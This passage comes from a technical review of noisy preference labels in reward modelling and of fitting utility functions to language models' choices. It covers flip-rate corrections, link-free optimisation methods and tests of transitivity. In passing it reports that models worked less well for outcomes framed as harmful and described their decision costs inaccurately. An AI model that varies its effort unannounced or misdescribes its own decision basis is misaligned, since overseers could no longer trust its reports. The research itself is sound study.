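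But a different link can produce nearly the same probabilities as flipped labels. The Cauchy link, whose random terms are more often very large, predicts 88.9 per cent for A over C with no flipped labels. Distinguishing that from 88.4 per cent would take about 30,000 comparisons. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) warns that identifying unknown noise rates depends entirely on the assumed formula, and that slight departures from it can greatly change the estimated rates.

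Developers can estimate the flip rate more reliably by auditing some labels. If they audit 200 labels and find 20 flipped, the estimated rate is 10 per cent, with a margin of error of about four points, and the reward gap for an 80 per cent win rate lies between about 1.66 and 2.42. The audit must establish what the annotator meant to choose. Asking a second annotator isn't enough, because two annotators who each choose A with probability 0.8 will disagree 32 per cent of the time even if neither misclicks.

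*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) estimated the flip rate on real comparisons without an audit. Experts compared the electronic band structures of crystals in pairs, and the researchers fitted a reward function and a flip rate together. They estimated that about 5 per cent of the 3,504 labels were wrong. Yet 21 per cent of the votes disagreed with a standard numerical score for the property in question, so the experts seemed to be applying a different criterion rather than just making mistakes.

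To check this, Okabe and colleagues had ten experts judge the same 200 pairs of band structures. If two experts each departed from the score on 20 per cent of pairs, independently, they would disagree on 32 per cent. Actual disagreement was lower than this calculation predicts for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts. Experts could also err on the same pairs because some band structures are harder to compare, so the researchers rely on how far disagreement falls below the prediction after allowing for difficulty. Even then, we can't tell from the experts' agreement whether they share a preference or a bias.

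### Learning the policy without knowing the link

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, drops the logit link and lets the data determine its shape. As in DPO, each candidate language model π implies a reward gap between two answers:

t = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x)).

For the best model, this is the true reward gap divided by β. The probability of choosing y is therefore some increasing function of t, and the unknown β simply becomes part of that function. Cosslett, and later Klein and Spady, had solved this problem for utilities with a short list of weights. Kallus extends their methods to language models, under four main assumptions:

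- The same link applies to every comparison, so the choice probability depends only on the reward gap.
- The best model, among those within a fixed divergence from the starting model, is one that the developers can reach by training.
- The comparisons cover the answers that the starting model would give.
- If two candidate models explain the choices equally well, their implied rewards differ only in scale and by a constant for each prompt.

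The fourth assumption holds naturally if there are at least three possible answers and the comparisons are varied enough, because reward gaps have to add up. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, then A is better than C by 2. Squaring the gaps would preserve their order, but they would become 1, 1 and 4, which no longer add up.

The developers don't need to know the scale of the rewards, because they fix the divergence from the starting model instead of β. They also don't need to know how good the answers to one prompt are compared with those to another. They can therefore find the best model without fully identifying the reward function.

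Kallus proposes three versions of the method. The profiled version follows Cosslett and finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate. The orthogonalised version follows Klein and Spady and estimates the curve by local averaging. Errors in this curve affect the result only in proportion to their square. This version cannot distinguish the true rewards from their negatives, so a final step checks that the favoured answer is chosen more often when the implied gap is larger. The ranking version needs no curve. It takes two comparisons at a time and checks whether the implied gap is higher in the one where the first answer won.

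All three converge to the best model under their respective conditions. Kallus gives no rate for the profiled version. For simple classes of models, the errors of the other two shrink roughly like √(log n/n) with n comparisons. For richer classes, the ranking version has a much weaker guarantee. In one case its bound shrinks like n^(−1/12), compared with n^(−1/4) for the orthogonalised version, so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data for the ranking version and 16 times as much for the orthogonalised one. The theorems assume exact optimisation, which is unrealistic for neural networks. The practical ranking version replaces the all-or-nothing count with a logistic curve, which the theorem doesn't cover.

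Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices among ten actions, with 1,000 comparisons in each of 1,000 runs. A setting s controlled how far the link departed from the logit. At s = 1.5, the largest departure, the simulated annotator hardly reacted to small gaps. It chose the better option 51 per cent of the time at a gap of 0.5 and 75 per cent of the time at a gap of 1.5. Interpreting these rates with a logit model would make the second gap seem about 31 times the first, when it is only three times as large.

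All the methods did well when the link was a logit. As s grew, DPO and the ranking version both got worse, though the ranking version handled small departures somewhat better. The profiled version was less accurate, but its accuracy stayed roughly constant, and the orthogonalised version was best throughout. Kallus then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on simulated choices between answers to 5,000 prompts. DPO again got worse as the link departed from the logit, but this time the ranking version was the most stable of the new methods. The experiment had only four repetitions. Because the choices were simulated, with "true" rewards from another reward model, it provides no evidence of how far real annotators depart from the logit.

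### Using only the direction of preference

Kallus's method learns from a fixed set of comparisons. If the developers can keep asking for new ones during training, they can avoid estimating the link altogether. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, do this with a loop that uses only which of two policies is better:

1. Change the current policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Produce a batch of D runs with the old policy and D runs with the new one, and ask which batch is better on average. Repeat this N times.
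3. If the new policy wins the majority, move the parameters in that direction. Otherwise, move them the opposite way.

A random direction that improves the policy must point at least partly uphill, so these steps go uphill on average. The link must be smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric between the two batches, and it must equal one half when they are equally good. The average reward must also change smoothly with the parameters.

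With d parameters, runs of length H and T updates, the expected slope at a randomly selected update is at most of order

√d × [√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) N^(1/4)) + √H/D^(1/4)],

up to logarithmic factors, where σ′(0) is the steepness of the link at zero. A slope near zero means that no small change would help much, although a very different policy might still be better. To halve the bound, the developers need 4 times as many updates, 16 times as many votes per update and batches 16 times as large, or 1,024 times as many runs in total. The factor √d also makes the bound very weak for a language model with billions of parameters.

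A policy that does slightly better on most runs but fails badly on a few can win most single comparisons and still be worse on average, a reversal like those caused by lopsided noise. Comparing batches protects against this, since averages over large batches would usually reveal the difference if it were big enough. But Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average of a large batch.

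The experiments used two simulated robots and a simulated judge, whose link was either a logit or a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. The table shows the average reward of the final policy. All the methods except Sign-SZPO and the evolution strategy assumed a logit link.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logit judge | HalfCheetah, linear judge | Hopper, logit judge | Hopper, linear judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
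| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| DPO with new comparisons | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG, which inverts the assumed link | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG is the closest comparison, because it makes similar random changes but also uses the assumed link to estimate how much better the new policy is. It scored slightly higher than the evolution strategy with the logit judge and lost more with the linear one. The wrong link is probably not the only reason, because the evolution strategy makes no assumption about the link and still lost about 400 points on Hopper with the linear judge. This suggests that the two judges also differed in how informative their answers were. The experiments used one vote and one run per batch, far fewer than the theory calls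 for. Zhang and Ying explain that the robots' movements were mostly deterministic, so single runs were a good guide to average performance.

### Noise that varies from item to item

Both link-free methods assume one link for all comparisons, and the standard flip corrections assume one flip rate. But annotators are more consistent on some questions than on others. They rarely disagree about an answer that books a meeting at the wrong time, but they may well disagree about whether practical advice or sympathy is the better response to someone in distress. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) therefore argues that noise models with a constant rate do not fit preference data.

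Applying the same correction to every pair can make the ratio between estimated reward gaps less accurate. Suppose annotators prefer one answer 80 per cent of the time in both an easy pair and a hard pair, but flip 5 per cent of labels on the easy pair and 25 per cent on the hard one. The recorded win rates are then 77 and 65 per cent. Without correction, the estimated gaps are 1.21 and 0.62, although both should be 1.39. Correcting both with the average flip rate of 15 per cent gives 2.05 and 0.92. The average gap is now about right, but the ratio between the two has risen from 1.95 to 2.23, when it should be 1.

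Maximum score requires only that the majority choice be correct, which holds even if flip rates vary, as long as they stay below one half. However, Kallus notes that without a common link there is little hope of learning more than the direction of each preference, unless the rewards have a simple form such as a weighted sum.

Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate for each comparison. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts the rate from features of the pair, such as the length of the answers and how difficult the text is for the language model to predict. Training alternates between improving the flip rates and improving the language model, which minimises

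−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

where ε is now the rate for that comparison. In their main experiment, they flipped labels in UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons between language model answers, and trained the small model Pythia-1B on the result. The table shows how often the trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly.

| Share of labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
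| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The uniform corrections helped a little at low flip rates, but rDPO did worse than guessing when 40 per cent of labels were flipped. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B at the same flip rate, FA-DPO scored 78.9 per cent, while DPO, cDPO and rDPO scored between 64 and 66 per cent. Random noise seems to do less damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that random noise in 25 per cent of labels lowered a reward model's score on a standard benchmark only from 0.843 to 0.804, though the models and tests were different.

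The experiment suited FA-DPO because Xu and colleagues flipped a label whenever a formula based on the pair's features exceeded a threshold. Labels for some kinds of pair were therefore always wrong, and FA-DPO could learn which kinds. FA-DPO used only some of the formula's features, those based on length. Even so, real labeling mistakes may be much less predictable than these.

FA-DPO also doesn't fully identify the reward, because its loss stays the same if we replace p by 1 − p and ε by 1 − ε. A reward function and its negative can therefore fit the labels equally well, one with a flip rate of 10 per cent and the other with 90 per cent, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent. The same swap could happen for only some kinds of pair, such as those with long answers. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimated flip rates converge if the reward model is already accurate, so something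 else must first lead training to the correct reward rather than its negative. In practice they rely on an initial period of training, when the language model tends to learn general patterns before it memorises wrong labels.

A few clean labels can help estimate the noise. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) study ratings of single answers as good or bad, and allow each answer its own error rate in each direction. They point out that noisy labels alone generally don't identify these rates. Their method starts with a guess at the rates and uses it to correct the noisy ratings. It then adjusts the rates to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the corrected ratings and a small set of clean ones, treating answers with similar content as close. Finally, it trains the reward model with a corrected loss like that of rDPO, but with the estimated rates for each answer.

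In their tests, 5 per cent of the training labels were clean. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the uncorrected reward model had an R² of −0.187, which is worse than always guessing the average. Correcting with a single flip rate raised this to 0.100, and estimating a rate for each answer raised it to 0.343. R² increased in the same order on two other datasets, from 0.383 to 0.423 to 0.483 on one and from 0.652 to 0.689 to 0.803 on the other. The single-rate version also had to use the same rate for both directions of error, which may explain some of the difference.

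Clean labels alone were not enough. On HelpSteer, seven of the eight rival methods that used them scored below 0.286, the best score of any method without them. Pan and colleagues also used the better reward model to train a language model, Qwen3-8B. Its safety score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, was 0.794, compared with 0.665 when trained with the uncorrected reward model.

Pan and colleagues simulated the noise and treated the datasets' original labels as clean, though those labels contain errors. If the people who supply the clean labels share a bias with the other annotators, the method will preserve it. Pan and colleagues leave pairwise comparisons, the usual data for reward models, to future work.

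## Estimating the utilities of language models

Researchers also fit utility functions to the choices of language models, to find out which outcomes a model favours and whether training has given it unintended preferences. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models have more coherent ones. In later studies, researchers dispute whether one utility function plus noise describes the choices.

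### Fitting a utility to a model's answers

Researchers usually describe two outcomes to a language model, ask which it prefers, and repeat this for many pairs. They show each pair in both orders, in case the model tends to pick the first option. Then they fit a random utility model to the answers and check its predictions on held-out pairs.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a common version of the fit, in which each outcome's utility varies independently around its own average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two utilities therefore has a standard deviation of √2, which gives a probit link. If the averages differ by 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76 per cent of the time. The study covers 500 concepts, which form 124,750 pairs, but uses only 12,500 comparisons.

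One source of noise in a language model's choices is unusually well understood. The model gives every possible next word or symbol a score, then picks one at random with probabilities that depend on the scores and on a setting called temperature. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this is exactly a random utility model with a logit link, in which the score is the utility and the temperature is the spread of the noise. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring word or symbol. A researcher who can read the scores doesn't need to estimate this noise.

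But the scores can change for reasons unrelated to the outcomes. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments. All twelve were averse to risk, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. Yet moving an option within the list, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change how strongly a model favoured one investment over another.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three, each outcome was a number of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas. They held back 5 per cent of the pairs of outcomes in each domain. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices on these pairs, and 88.9 per cent in the worst of the 28 fits.

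Some of these choices were easy to predict, because the models almost always preferred to save more members of the same group. Accuracy was highest for religions (98.6 per cent), where the numbers saved went up to 1,000, and lowest for policies (92.1 per cent), where the options had no quantities to compare. The models answered at a temperature of zero, so asking the same question again should give the same answer. Most of what the fit treats as noise must therefore come from the order of the options and from choices that contradict the estimated ranking.

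### Preferences that did not work as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it had ranked highly. They told each model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The tasks were essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each model wrote two entries for the same task, one for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third.

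Each combination of model, task and domain had 75 pairs of entries, for a total of 8,400 pairs. Three other language models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided. The table compares this experiment with three others that used the same tasks and judging method. The win rates exclude ties.

| Entry whose win rate is shown | Entry it competed with | Win rate | 95% interval |
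|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a high-utility outcome | Written for a low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Written after a strong appeal for effort | Written without the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Written by a model told it was "world-class" | Written by a model told it was "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Written for a harmful outcome | Written with no outcome at stake | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

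The appeal for effort improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement. High-utility outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs, so they may have missed a small effect.

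The models may not have believed in the sponsor, although harmful outcomes did lower the quality of their work. The result also doesn't mean that their earlier choices were arbitrary, since a professional translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. But an analyst can't assume that a utility function fitted to a model's answers will predict how hard the model works for an outcome.

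### Are the inconsistencies noise around one ranking?

Suppose a model chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time. If the random terms are independent and identically distributed, the same increasing link function converts the utility gap between any two options into a choice probability. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. The model must therefore choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that the model choose A over C at least half the time.

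In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the strong condition on seven models. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. For every three items A, B and C, they measured how far A's win rate over C fell below the higher of A's win rate over B and B's win rate over C, counting the shortfall as zero if there was none. They then averaged these shortfalls.

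Sampling error alone would produce some shortfalls. To estimate their size, Chawla and colleagues calculated each item's average win rate against all the others. They fitted an increasing curve that predicts the result of each pair from the difference between the two averages, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones for every model on every task, even when the question's wording and the order of the options were fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for one model on city populations to 9.2 points for another on the car dilemmas.

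Some of the violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test has two weaknesses. First, the average win rates only approximate the utilities, so the smallest excesses are weak evidence. Second, the researchers labelled the options with random letters, but in the algorithm they describe, each pair of items keeps the same two letters in all its questions. If a model is biased toward some letters, repeating the question won't remove the effect on a pair's results, and the published checks didn't control for it.

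Even a sound rejection of the strong condition wouldn't rule out a single ranking. When Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy this condition, they mean models with independent and identically distributed noise. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the model's valuation of A is noisier than its valuations of B and C. If the noise is normal, and the noise difference has a standard deviation of 4 in comparisons with A but 1 between B and C, the model chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time, B over C 84 per cent, and A over C 69 per cent. This violates the strong condition, although the ranking never changes and the noise is independent.

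### One ranking with error, or several rankings?

A cycle of majority choices is harder to explain. Suppose a model answers each question according to one of three rankings, each equally likely:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The model therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, although it never makes a mistake. A single ranking with error rates below one half can't produce this cycle, because most choices between each pair would follow the ranking.

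The reverse does not hold. Several rankings often produce no cycle, as when a model uses one of them most of the time. There are also choices that no mixture of rankings can produce. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must put A above C, so every mixture satisfies

Pr(A over B) + Pr(B over C) − Pr(A over C) ≤ 1.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations on five models. Each model judged which of two moral violations was worse, for all 21 pairs of seven kinds of violation. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in all. The researchers read the answer probabilities directly, so there was no sampling error.

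A single ranking matched the majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets. If coin tosses had decided each set's 21 majorities, a single ranking would have matched them all in only about one set in 400. But the model followed its ranking at least 90 per cent of the time in every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings.

That last test can be strict when the probabilities are extreme. If a model chooses A over B and B over C 99 per cent of the time each, and A over C 97 per cent of the time, the sum above is 1.01 and no mixture fits, even though a single ranking with occasional errors explains these choices.

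Wasson and colleagues compared the 30 sets in one order of presentation with the same sets in the other, and in 26 cases the ranking or the pattern of violations changed. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, however, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of those models, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues conclude that averaging created the consistent rankings. But if each set combined the same underlying ranking with a different disturbance, averaging could have revealed that ranking even though no single set showed it. The averages alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which matters because the usual procedure also averages over both orders of presentation.

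A consistent ranking estimated from sampled answers may mean only that there are too few answers to detect a cycle. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore proposes a test that assumes that weak transitivity fails, rather than that it holds, and requires evidence to reject that assumption. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60 per cent of the answers. By Toyoda's formula, establishing weak transitivity at the 5 per cent level then requires about 105 answers for each pair. At 55 per cent, it requires about 420.

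Chawla and colleagues favour several rankings. They fitted a mixture of up to five logit models, each with its own utilities and its own probability of answering at random. On held-out pairs, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single logit model in most cases, and it helped most with the car dilemmas and half-lives. But logit noise and random answers can be written as mixtures of rankings, so this model must also satisfy the inequality above and could not exactly reproduce the 47 sets that failed Wasson and colleagues' test.

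Several rankings can't fully explain the violations either. For Gemma 4 31B, fitting the mixture gave only one ranking on three of the four tasks, yet the model violated the strong condition on all of them. Several rankings also need not reflect competing values. On city populations, one model's main ranking put Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two others put it third. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities.

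### Counting the rankings

Adding rankings always improves the fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposes to minimise

λ × (number of rankings) + (number of unexplained choices),

where a choice counts as explained if at least one of the rankings would lead to it. The weight λ is the number of extra choices that a new ranking must explain to be worth adding.

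In Liang's example, diners choose from menus with up to ten main dishes. They usually order the dish that is hardest to cook if frog legs are also on the menu, which they take as a sign of a good chef, and the easiest one otherwise. The analyst doesn't know any of this. Out of 1,000 choices, one ranking leaves about 534 unexplained, two leave 69, three leave 37 and four leave 5. Adding a penalty of λ = 100 per ranking gives totals of 634, 269, 337 and 405. The method picks the smallest total, so it correctly finds two rankings and treats the remaining choices as errors. It gives the same answer for any λ between about 33 and 464, and Liang recommends checking for a wide range like this. Liang also proves that with enough data and a suitable λ, the method finds the true number of rankings with high probability, provided the rankings lead to sufficiently different choices.

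To apply Liang's method to language models, researchers would have to ask them to choose from menus of three or more options. With pairs, any ranking and its reverse together explain every possible answer, so the method never finds more than two rankings, and it may find a second one that doesn't exist. Suppose a model has one ranking and errs in 15 per cent of 1,000 pairwise answers. With λ = 100, one ranking scores 100 + 150 = 250, but adding its reverse lowers the total to 200. It would also help to record the wording and order of each question, since Liang shows that information about the context can reveal the rankings themselves under certain conditions.

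### When different questions imply different utilities

Some researchers ask language models for numbers instead of choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another.

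Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and the flights cost $350 and $280. The first offer is then worth $50 more than its price and the second $20 more, so the second would have to become $30 cheaper to match the first. If the model answers $10 when asked directly for that reduction, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers. Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers to reduce random noise and still found large inconsistencies, especially between the two types of question. Their test is stricter than a test of rankings because it requires the amounts to agree, so a model could rank every offer consistently and still fail.

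A model's description of its own preferences may not match its choices either. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient was ill. Separately, they asked each model to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They used a logit model to estimate how each language model weighed a missed illness and a deferral against a false alarm. As with Laidlaw and Russell's doctor, the probabilities at which the decision changes reveal how bad each outcome is relative to the others. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a deferral half as bad, the best policy is to rule out illness below 12.5 per cent, diagnose it above 50 per cent, and defer in between.

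The decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with the estimated costs. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models what costs they used, none accurately described the ones behind its decisions. The models also had trouble adopting costs that the researchers specified. The estimates rely on the probabilities that the models report. Suppose a model without the option to defer starts diagnosing illness at a reported probability of 20 per cent, but its decisions treat that as 10 per cent. The estimate would be that a missed illness counts four times as much as a false alarm, when in the model's decisions it counts nine times as much. Yamin and colleagues tried other ways of asking for the probabilities and found no significant change in their results.

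### Predicting well with the wrong model

A utility function can predict nearly all of a model's choices even if they do not come from a single ranking. Suppose there are 150 outcomes in 50 groups of three. The model always ranks the groups in the same order, but its choices within each group form a cycle. The best possible ranking orders the groups correctly and gets one pair wrong in each group. That is 50 errors among 11,175 pairs, so the accuracy is 99.6 per cent. With enough answers for each pair, a test would still reject the hypothesis that the choices come from a single ranking with error, because the cycles would persist.

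Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found a similar gap between prediction and consistency. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had language models compare every version with 30 other statements. A more desirable version should win at least as often as a less desirable one when compared with the same statement. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-version sequences had win rates that never fell as desirability rose.

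A simple logit model, in which each step up the scale adds the same amount of utility, predicted held-out choices well. Given one trial in which the language model chose the version and one in which it didn't, the logit model gave the version a higher probability of being chosen in the first trial 91.8 per cent of the time. The figure was 66.4 per cent when the steps were shuffled. When the language models compared two versions directly, they chose the more desirable one 97.3 per cent of the time. They usually recognised the order, but often failed to follow it when comparing the versions with something else.

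Random noise can also put a sequence out of order, which complicates the interpretation of the 59.5 per cent figure. If the true win rates rose from 20 to 80 per cent in steps of ten points, and each observed rate came from 20 independent answers, fewer than 30 per cent of sequences would stay in order. But Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, and the models' answers to most questions were nearly unanimous, so independent sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the reversals.

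Reasoning before answering raised the share of ordered sequences from 25 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano, and from 41 to 59 per cent for the full GPT-5.4. It lowered the share from 80 to 71 per cent for GLM-4.5. Wasson and colleagues tested models only without reasoning, so their results may not apply to models that reason first.

How much a rejection matters depends on how the fitted utility is used. In the example with 150 outcomes, it predicts choices between groups very well. Within a group, however, the model usually prefers another outcome to the one that the fitted utility ranks first. An assistant that used the fitted utility to pick the best of three close options would therefore pick one that the model usually likes less than another of the three.
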